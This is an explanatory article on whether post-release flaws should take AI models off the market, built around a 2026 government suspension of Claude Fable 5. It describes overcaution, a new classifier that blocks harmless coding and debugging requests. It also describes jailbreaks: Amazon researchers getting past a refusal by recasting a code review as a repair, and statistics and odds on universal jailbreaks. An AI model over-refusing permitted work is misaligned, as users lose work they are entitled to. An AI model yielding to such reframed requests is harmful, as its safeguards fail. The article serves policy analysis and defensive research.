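# When a flaw found after release should take software or an AI model off the market

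## What does it mean to pull a product over a flaw found after release?

Makers of complex products release them with flaws that nobody has found yet. When someone finds one, the maker or a public authority has to decide whether to repair the product while people keep using it, limit what it can do, or take it off the market. Carmakers, software companies and safety regulators have faced that decision for decades. It became a public dispute in artificial intelligence on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5 and a sister model. The government was acting on a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected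 that applying the same standard to every developer would more or less halt new releases.

The company spoke of "recalling" a model, while the government had ordered it to suspend access. Some of the disagreement comes from people using these words loosely.

### Flaws, defects and vulnerabilities

A flaw is any way in which a product falls short of what its maker intended or what its users can reasonably expect. Some flaws, such as a scratch on a phone's case, are too minor to justify taking the product off sale.

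In product-safety law, a defect is a fault in design, manufacture or performance. A kettle whose handle comes loose when the kettle is full has a defect, because it will scald people even when they follow the instructions. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can deliberately use to make a product do what its maker meant to prevent. A front-door lock that springs open when knocked sharply in the right place has a vulnerability, because it works normally for its owner but a burglar who learns about the knock can open it. An exploit is a worked-out means of using a vulnerability, such as a mallet and the knowledge of where to strike the lock. In software, an exploit is usually a piece of code.

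The kettle and the lock need different kinds of estimate. The kettle's manufacturer can count loose handles and work out roughly how many people will be hurt next year. The lock has no such failure rate, because the danger depends on who knows about the knock and what they want, and it rises sharply when word spreads. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) observe the same pattern in software in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Once a vulnerability becomes public, they write, the risk usually rises because attackers are then more likely to build exploits for it. They add that any organisation that runs software accepts, by default, the risk of vulnerabilities it does not know about. A discovery therefore changes how many people can abuse the product, even though the product itself stays the same.

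Lawmakers accept some risk in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers general consumer goods, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It allows a safe product to carry "the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", so long as they are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. A product is not considered dangerous just because a safer one is on sale. Whether a flaw requires a recall therefore depends on how probable and how severe the harm is, and the threshold differs between industries.

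### Patch, suspension, withdrawal, recall

A patch removes or blocks a flaw while the product stays in use, like the update a phone installs overnight. A suspension removes access until someone has met a stated condition, as when a fairground closes a ride until an inspector has seen the new bolts. A withdrawal ends supply but leaves products already sold with their owners, as when a shop clears a toy from its shelves and children keep the ones they have. A recall deals with the products people already own. The maker offers the owners a repair, a replacement or a refund, or asks for the product back.

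European law distinguishes withdrawal from recall in much the same way. The European Union defines a recall of consumer goods as a measure to get a product back from consumers, and a withdrawal as a measure to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines recall more broadly for AI systems, so that it also includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that organisations already have. Anthropic's choice of verb was defensible under that wording, since switching off a model disables its use. But "suspension" is more exact, because customers had nothing to send back and access returned within three weeks.

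### What a jailbreak gets past

A powerful AI model can do things that its developer does not want it to do for just anyone, such as writing code to break into a computer. The developer usually leaves the ability in place and restricts its use. One way is to train the model to decline certain requests. Another is to add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous.

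A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. As with the lock, the weak spot in the safeguards is the vulnerability and the jailbreak is the exploit. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak, like a master key, unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviours.

Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin around the harmful ones. A user can therefore get past the classifier and still reach nothing that needed protecting. Anthropic puts the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor class. The company is judging its own product, and the industry has no agreed severity scale for checking that judgment. Even so, the distinction is sound, because evidence that someone got past a safeguard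 does not establish that they obtained a dangerous capability.

### The range of responses

Between carrying on as before and ending a product there are several intermediate steps. They run, roughly, from mild to severe:

| Response | What the maker does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Leaves the product as it is and watches for accidents or misuse | A bank keeps its app running and looks out for odd logins |
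| Warn users | Tells people how to avoid the danger | A heater company writes to buyers: keep it a metre from the curtains |
| Filter | Blocks dangerous inputs or outputs and lets the rest through | An email service stops one type of attachment |
| Restrict features or users | Turns off a function, or keeps it for people it has vetted | A carmaker disables automatic parking |
| Roll back | Puts an earlier version back into service | A games company undoes last week's update |
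| Suspend | Stops access until it has met a stated condition | A railway parks one class of train until engineers have checked the axles |
| Withdraw for good | Ends supply | A furniture company stops selling a bunk bed |

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) propose a similar toolkit for AI models, with more intermediate options. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests per hour, cut back features, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. They advise matching the tool to the threat. Filtering outputs suits cases where one answer could do great damage, such as a design for a biological weapon. A cap on the rate of use may be enough when the damage comes from volume, as with mass-produced misinformation.

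Developers can also combine these steps. When Fable 5's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in effect applying a filter and a rollback to that one request. The company also restricts access by user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available in September 2026 but limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

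The order of severity is only approximate. A strict filter may hinder a programmer more than a return to last month's version would. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the flaw, so O'Brien and colleagues allow for pulling earlier versions along with the current one when it is unclear whether they share the flaw.

Patching is not in the table because most of the steps listed there are taken while waiting for a patch. According to Souppaya and Scarfone, patching or upgrading is the only response that can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing some function. But a patch may take days, weeks or months to arrive, and it will never come if the vendor has stopped supporting the product. An interim mitigation is a temporary measure short of suspension, such as a stricter filter or limited access, used in the meantime. Once a patch is available, testing it before installation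 lowers the risk that it breaks something else, but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

### Why the form of the product limits the choice

Not every maker can take every step. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake hose has to trace the owners and get each car into a garage, and some owners never bring theirs in.

The maker of installed software writes a patch once, but every copy keeps the flaw until somebody updates it. There are often good reasons for delay. Souppaya and Scarfone mention organisations that must wait for a scheduled outage or test the patch against other programs first, and heavily regulated equipment that must be recertified after any change. Even an installed patch can be lost, for instance when someone restores an old version from a backup.

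A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls or contracts for, and users reach it over the internet. The provider can change it for everyone within hours, or switch it off. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the same day that it was removing access. But a provider may not be able to remove access for only some users. The order concerned foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the models for Americans too because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A provider can restrict particular users only to the extent that it can identify them, which is harder when they reach the model through another company's application.

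An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, anyone can download. Nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites can delete the files, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* this is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

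In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe what else a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, so even monitoring, the mildest response, has to rely on indirect signs such as abuse of comparable hosted systems. It can supply a classifier with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can easily disable it. They conclude that if a model turns out after release to be too dangerous, only "ecosystem-level responses" remain, meaning measures by hosting platforms and by companies that build on the model. This admission is somewhat more credible because the Chinese company Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops such models itself.

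One approach is to decide whether to withhold a model before its weights are public. The release of GLM-5.3 followed this approach. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then a hosted service gave wider access, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. While a model is only hosted, its developer has the full range of responses to a flaw. Publishing the weights permanently removes most of those responses, but it also lets many more outsiders study the model, which improves the chance of finding its flaws.

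A suspension order works on a hosted model but has little effect on an open-weight model that is already in circulation. If both have the same flaw, authorities can effectively remove only the hosted model, even though its provider could still have monitored and repaired it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether to pull a product can err by leaving a dangerous one in use or by removing an acceptable one, and the two mistakes harm different people.

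Leaving a dangerous product in use harms other people before it harms the maker. A defect mostly injures the product's own users, but a vulnerability often harms people who never used it. For example, a criminal may lock a hospital's files with the help of software or an AI model that the hospital never bought. The maker's share of the harm, from lawsuits and a damaged reputation, comes later and is less certain.

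Removing an acceptable product harms its users and the people who depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down an AI model can break the applications other companies have built on it, which in some industries could cause serious economic loss or even deaths. They note that Microsoft pulled its early chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it, and they worry that firms will hesitate more as their models become embedded in other products. The developer also loses money, and a cautious one may lose customers to a rival that would have left its model running.

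A maker loses money as soon as it pulls a product, while much of the harm from leaving a flawed product in use falls on outsiders, so the maker has a reason to leave a doubtful product in use. Officials probably have the opposite incentive, because a disaster they failed to prevent is easier to trace to them than the work that thousands of people could not do during a needless suspension.

Souppaya and Scarfone describe a related bias inside organisations. Managers tend to see downtime caused by a patch as self-inflicted, and downtime caused by an attack as harm done by somebody else. Souppaya and Scarfone consider this misleading, because an organisation can largely control the first but hardly the second. The argument partly applies to suspensions. A suspension does far less damage if customers have notice and a substitute they have already tested than if it comes without warning on a Friday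 evening.

The decision to pull a product usually comes before the evidence is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem in policy on new technology the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks a useless or unnecessary rule and waiting risks serious harm. For a single flaw in a hosted product, there is a reason to act early, because a mistaken suspension can be lifted the day someone shows the mistake, while a successful attack cannot be reversed that way. But this reasoning holds only if suspensions are rare. Every complex product has undiscovered flaws, so a regulator who suspended a product each time one was found would mostly remove acceptable products.

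## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was switched off in June 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public. Mythos could find unknown vulnerabilities in software and combine several into a working attack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave it first to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their own products before criminals had anything similar. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. According to Scientific American, the makers of the Firefox browser used an early version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities, which they later fixed.

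On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards meant to keep the public from using Mythos's most dangerous capabilities. The first headlines overstated the difference between the two. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) said that Fable 5 would not carry out cybersecurity tasks at all. Anyone who expected that would see any useful answer about a software flaw as a failure of the safeguards.

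When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that narrow jailbreaks of the model's safeguards were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's launch documentation, that the UK institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. Anthropic maintains that no tester found a universal jailbreak.

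A source close to Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, said that the company had notified officials in Washington several times about the upcoming release and that they had not objected.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of the model's safeguards. It is still unclear why Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, ran the tests. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether the company had acted on its own or at the request of the White House. She cites an unnamed source in Politico who said that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the model.

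The fullest outside description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerability reports. Anthropic showed her the report privately, and she believes she is the only outside expert to have read it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and added new code containing vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but when they asked it to fix the code, it did. After several more manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing whether the fixes worked.

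Anthropic describes the same report in slightly more worrying terms, saying that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. The two descriptions may well refer to the same output. An obvious way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop, so a defender's test can contain nearly the same code as an attacker's demonstration.

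Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

The company tested its own product at a time when it badly wanted to resume sales. The result is still plausible, because much of the code contained flaws that were already public. But the test covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. It doesn't show what the same technique might have gotten from Fable 5 on harder code, where a Mythos-class model should do better than the others.

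Early accounts disagreed about who had found the flaw. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentioned Amazon and a separate security researcher, while CNAS mentioned Amazon and several other companies. Anthropic's account of 30 June traces the order to the Amazon report alone. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that week, which may explain some of the confusion, since they could have called about a jailbreak without having found one.

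### From a telephone call to an order

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was handling the government's response to Mythos because of what such a model could do to banks. Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent the same day and added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

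Other news outlets reported it differently. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, compares two of their accounts. The Financial Times reported that Jassy talked to officials on Friday about leading models in general. WIRED reported that he called Bessent on Friday about Fable 5 in particular, after failing to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The difference matters because a general worry about the industry is a poor reason to shut down one company's model.

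There are also two accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 pm Eastern call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Calls between Amodei and senior officials followed. In one, according to a Politico report that Nolan cites, Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

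The 90 minutes would have ended at 2:30. Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter and described it in a report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. He used powers Congress granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, notes. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

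### Why Americans lost access too

On its face, the order did not restrict American customers. But under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore covered many of Anthropic's own engineers, as well as foreign customers in the United States whom the company could not distinguish from its other customers.

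The government probably intended the model to be shut down for everyone. When Amodei told Lutnick that evening that Anthropic could not keep the model available on these terms, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to people familiar with the call, quoted in a Wall Street Journal passage that thezvi reproduces. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, also told Scientific American that a full shutdown may have been exactly what the administration wanted. It therefore makes more sense to judge the order as a suspension than as an export rule.

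It is harder to see why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's finding concerned a way round Fable 5's safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to organisations Anthropic had chosen. thezvi argues that even if the jailbreak was real, there was no reason to cut those organisations off in the middle of their defensive work.

Events before the launch suggest an explanation. Herrera and Nolan summarise a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and that the government had approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when officials asked. According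 to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon report gave officials an opportunity to do what part of the government already wanted.

### Did Anthropic refuse?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separated Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or take the model down, and he declined. He said the administration then issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw.

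Sacks said that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and he accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking similarly complained to Axios about Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". The source said there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

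The administration also answered Anthropic's comparison with other models. An official told Axios that the government did not regard those models as national security threats, because none of them reached the level of Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can do what the researchers got Fable 5 to do, because someone who gets past all of Fable 5's safeguards gains access to Mythos, a more capable model. Even a small bypass that yields nothing of value is then a warning that the safeguards as a whole may be weak.

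Anthropic replied that the barrier had worked where it mattered, saying that the technique got one kind of routine defensive work out of the model and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It also complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence and had not told it what the threat was. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its warning about a halt to new releases came in the same statement.

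Neither Sacks nor the source at Anthropic claims that the company took the models down when officials first asked, and neither disputes that it obeyed the written order within hours. They disagree about what officials asked for beforehand. Sacks says they offered a choice between a fix and a takedown, while the source describes only a demand for a takedown. The choice would have made little practical difference, because the deadline was 90 minutes and Anthropic's eventual fix involved training a new classifier, which it could hardly have done in that time. The company could have met the deadline only by switching the models off before disputing the demand.

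Anthropic should have paused the model voluntarily, according to thezvi, even though he thinks the government's technical case was worthless. He wants officials to be able to demand an emergency takedown when they have a good reason, and would give them some benefit of the doubt while they explain it. By that standard, Anthropic was wrong not to pause it that afternoon. It is impossible to know whether a voluntary pause would have been shorter than the one that followed, as officials claim, because they were defending their own decision.

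Little evidence supports either account. Sacks said his post was what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, and most of the other sources spoke anonymously. Neither side has published a record of the calls.

Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it thought a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the basis for that suspicion is even weaker. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not mentioned it when they discussed the jailbreak, and thezvi, citing The Verge, attributes the story to confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

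Some critics suspected that the administration issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the administration responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks controls on leading models may sometimes be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. The hostility is documented, but nobody has shown that it caused the order.

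### What outside experts made of the report

Moussouris called the order misguided. In her view, the researchers had made the kind of request that defenders routinely make: find the bug, fix it, and check that the fix works. No developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls cannot reach, have the same ability or soon will. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate their export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered people reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She then spent years on the US expert group that negotiated exemptions for them.

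She overstates one point when she says this was not a guardrail bypass at all. Fable 5 refused the work when the researchers asked one way and did it when they asked another way. Anthropic calls the technique a bypass, so by the company's definitions this was a jailbreak, though a minor one.

Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report, so her account of it calls for some caution. But nobody on the government's side has published a competing analysis, and thezvi had not come across anyone who disputed her account.

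He also suggests an experiment that could settle the question. It would give testers real software with an unrepaired vulnerability that Mythos found and exploited but the weaker models could not, without telling them where the flaw is. Some testers would use Amazon's technique on Fable 5, and others would work with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. If the first group did no better, the technique would add nothing. Anthropic's comparison is a weaker test because it used only tasks that Amazon's researchers had already completed.

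Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter on Monday 15 June asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop reports their view that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". They said other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could reproduce the results. Their opinion of the models is useful because they work with them professionally. It is weaker evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris writes that her colleagues had not yet read the report.

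Few independent experts supported the order, and their support had little to do with the jailbreak. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who remarked that a company that keeps promoting its product as a weapon will eventually find a government that believes it. This is a fair comment on Anthropic's publicity and helps explain why officials were alarmed, but it does not establish that Fable 5 was dangerous. Girnus himself noted that earlier attempts to control software exports had mostly failed.

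### Back in stages

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington over the weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can currently build. By Thursday, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would restore access and include a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

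Mythos 5 came back first. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, some customers could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while none could use the heavily guarded Fable 5. Fable 5 had to wait for better safeguards because the Commerce Department could not vet the general public as it could a list of organisations.

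The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on Tuesday 30 June. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on Wednesday 1 July, though customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations in the United States.

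Fable 5 was unavailable from the evening of 12 June until 1 July, which is 18 full days. Several reports called this a two-week ban, including Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Two weeks is correct for Mythos 5.

Before the controls were lifted, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, reviewed the safeguards. Its opinion is known only through Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If Anthropic reports CAISI's view of the old safeguards correctly, the government's own specialists thought well of what Lutnick had treated as inadequate. But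 the evidence for this is weak, because it is a one-sentence summary that Anthropic wrote just after resolving its dispute with the department.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic fixed the flaw by training a new safeguard classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The percentage applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block methods nobody has tried yet.

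Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, it was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the repair barely hinders an attacker who wants what Amazon's researchers obtained. The repair would matter more if the officials were right that the same method could have led to abilities that only Mythos has.

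The new classifier hinders ordinary users. Anthropic concedes that it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and users had already complained at launch that Fable 5 refused too much. Moussouris warned in June that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders. In July, she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations that need help with it will never qualify for Mythos. They now get a weaker model whenever the classifier wrongly flags a repair as an attack. It is unclear how often this happens, because Anthropic published a success rate for the classifier but no figure for the harmless requests it blocks.

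## Would withdrawing a model for any single flaw make release impossible?

Anthropic's warning about a halt to new releases is the conclusion of an argument, and the company left some of the steps unstated. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Every capable model has flaws that somebody will find after its release.
2. Fixing one flaw does not stop people from finding the next.
3. Under an any-flaw rule, a single demonstrated flaw, however minor, is enough to take a model off the market.

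Therefore no capable model stays on the market.

The third premise only defines the rule, so the argument depends on the other two, which are claims of fact. Even if both are true, they show only that no model would stay on the market continuously, which is weaker than Anthropic's claim that releases would halt. A model could be withdrawn, repaired and released again many times. Releases would effectively halt only if flaws were found quickly and repairs took a long time, and Anthropic's statement gives no figures for either. The rule would also affect more models than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic holds that narrow jailbreaks work on every safeguard in the industry. If so, the rule would remove models already on sale as well as new ones.

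### Has anyone released a model without such flaws?

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body whose staff attack the safeguards of leading models, often in partnership with the developers. They had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

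The institute tested two leading models released six months apart, looking for universal jailbreaks that would unlock help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took over seven hours and required a new attack. But biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, said that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

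Flaws also don't seem to disappear as models become more capable. The institute found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into defences.

In 2026, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue after release. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security vendor Penligent's reading of OpenAI's documentation.

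*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports results that look like a counterexample. The researchers started from 67 components of known attacks, most of them adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. They tried all 1,500 on four models, using harmful requests in five areas: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosive; and cyber. They tested each attack on a small sample of requests, moved those that did well to a larger sample, and tested those that did well again on the full set of 72 requests in each area. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72 requests in an area.

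| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay. The team also graded answers for detail and relevance but didn't directly check whether they were correct.

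Two models withstood the test, but it counted only universal jailbreaks. An attack that worked on half the requests in an area would not appear in the totals, although it would be more than enough to trigger a rule that withdraws a model for any flaw. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be powerful but often cost more to run. Finally, a random sample can miss universal jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random draws works, the usual statistical bound (at 95% confidence) is that fewer than about 0.3% of the pool would work. In a pool of 100 million, that still allows for some 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

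In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". That caution was justified, because a jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that held up in the leaderboard's tests, to help with cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, mentions the jailbreak.

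The newer models available by December 2026 could still be broken. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a contest held from 16 to 27 November. Participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 anonymous models and got 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. Every ranked model was broken, at rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In Gray Swan's own tests of safeguards against chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances were 2.9% and 6.2%.

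A great deal of evidence supports the first premise, that every model has flaws. No tester has yet found a capable model that is clearly free of them, though nobody can prove that this will hold for every future model.

### How the odds build up

An attempt on a well-defended model usually fails. The trouble for the developer is the number of attempts. Suppose, as an illustration, that each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding and that the attempts are independent of one another. Then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is

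1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 5,000, the chance of at least one success is about 99%. A safeguard ten times stronger (*p* = 0.0001) lowers that chance to 39%, but about 46,000 attempts raise it back to 99%. Over the 5.7 million attempts in the November contest, a one-in-a-million weakness would have a 99.7% chance of being found.

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. Attackers learn from refusals, so later attempts are often better. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. But attackers also copy one another, and 5,000 people pasting the same prompt from a forum amount to little more than one attempt. The developer may also ban accounts and repair weaknesses between attempts.

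Finding a flaw also takes skill. Of the 4,508 people in Gray Swan's contest, only 1,179 achieved a break, though the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If each message had had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have achieved one. Some of those who failed no doubt gave up early, but differences in skill probably explain much of the remaining gap. How soon someone finds a flaw in a model may therefore depend less on how many people use it than on whether a few hundred capable people take an interest in it.

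The formula also assumes the first premise, that *p* is above zero for every model. Suppose half of all models had *p* = 0.002 and nobody could break the other half. The average would still be 0.001, but attackers would break only half of the models, whether they made 5,000 attempts on each or 5 million. The calculation explains why attackers find small weaknesses in heavily used products, but it isn't evidence that every model has one. For that, the argument has to rely on the testers' record.

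### What a patch to a model fixes

The second premise is that flaws keep turning up even after repairs. Software is a natural comparison because people tend to think of a code fix as final. If a program fails to check a password, a programmer can add the check and close that particular hole.

Many code fixes are less complete than that. In the experiments for *P2Patch* (2026), an automated system wrote a patch that blocked a known exploit, and an attacking program then looked for another way to the same vulnerability. In 41 of 101 runs, it found one that reproduced the fault when run. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed the source code. Those rounds were not independent, because they belonged to continuing contests in which the attacker could read the patch and adapt. Neither experiment measures what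 a good human programmer would achieve, but both show that stopping one exploit is poor evidence that the weakness has gone.

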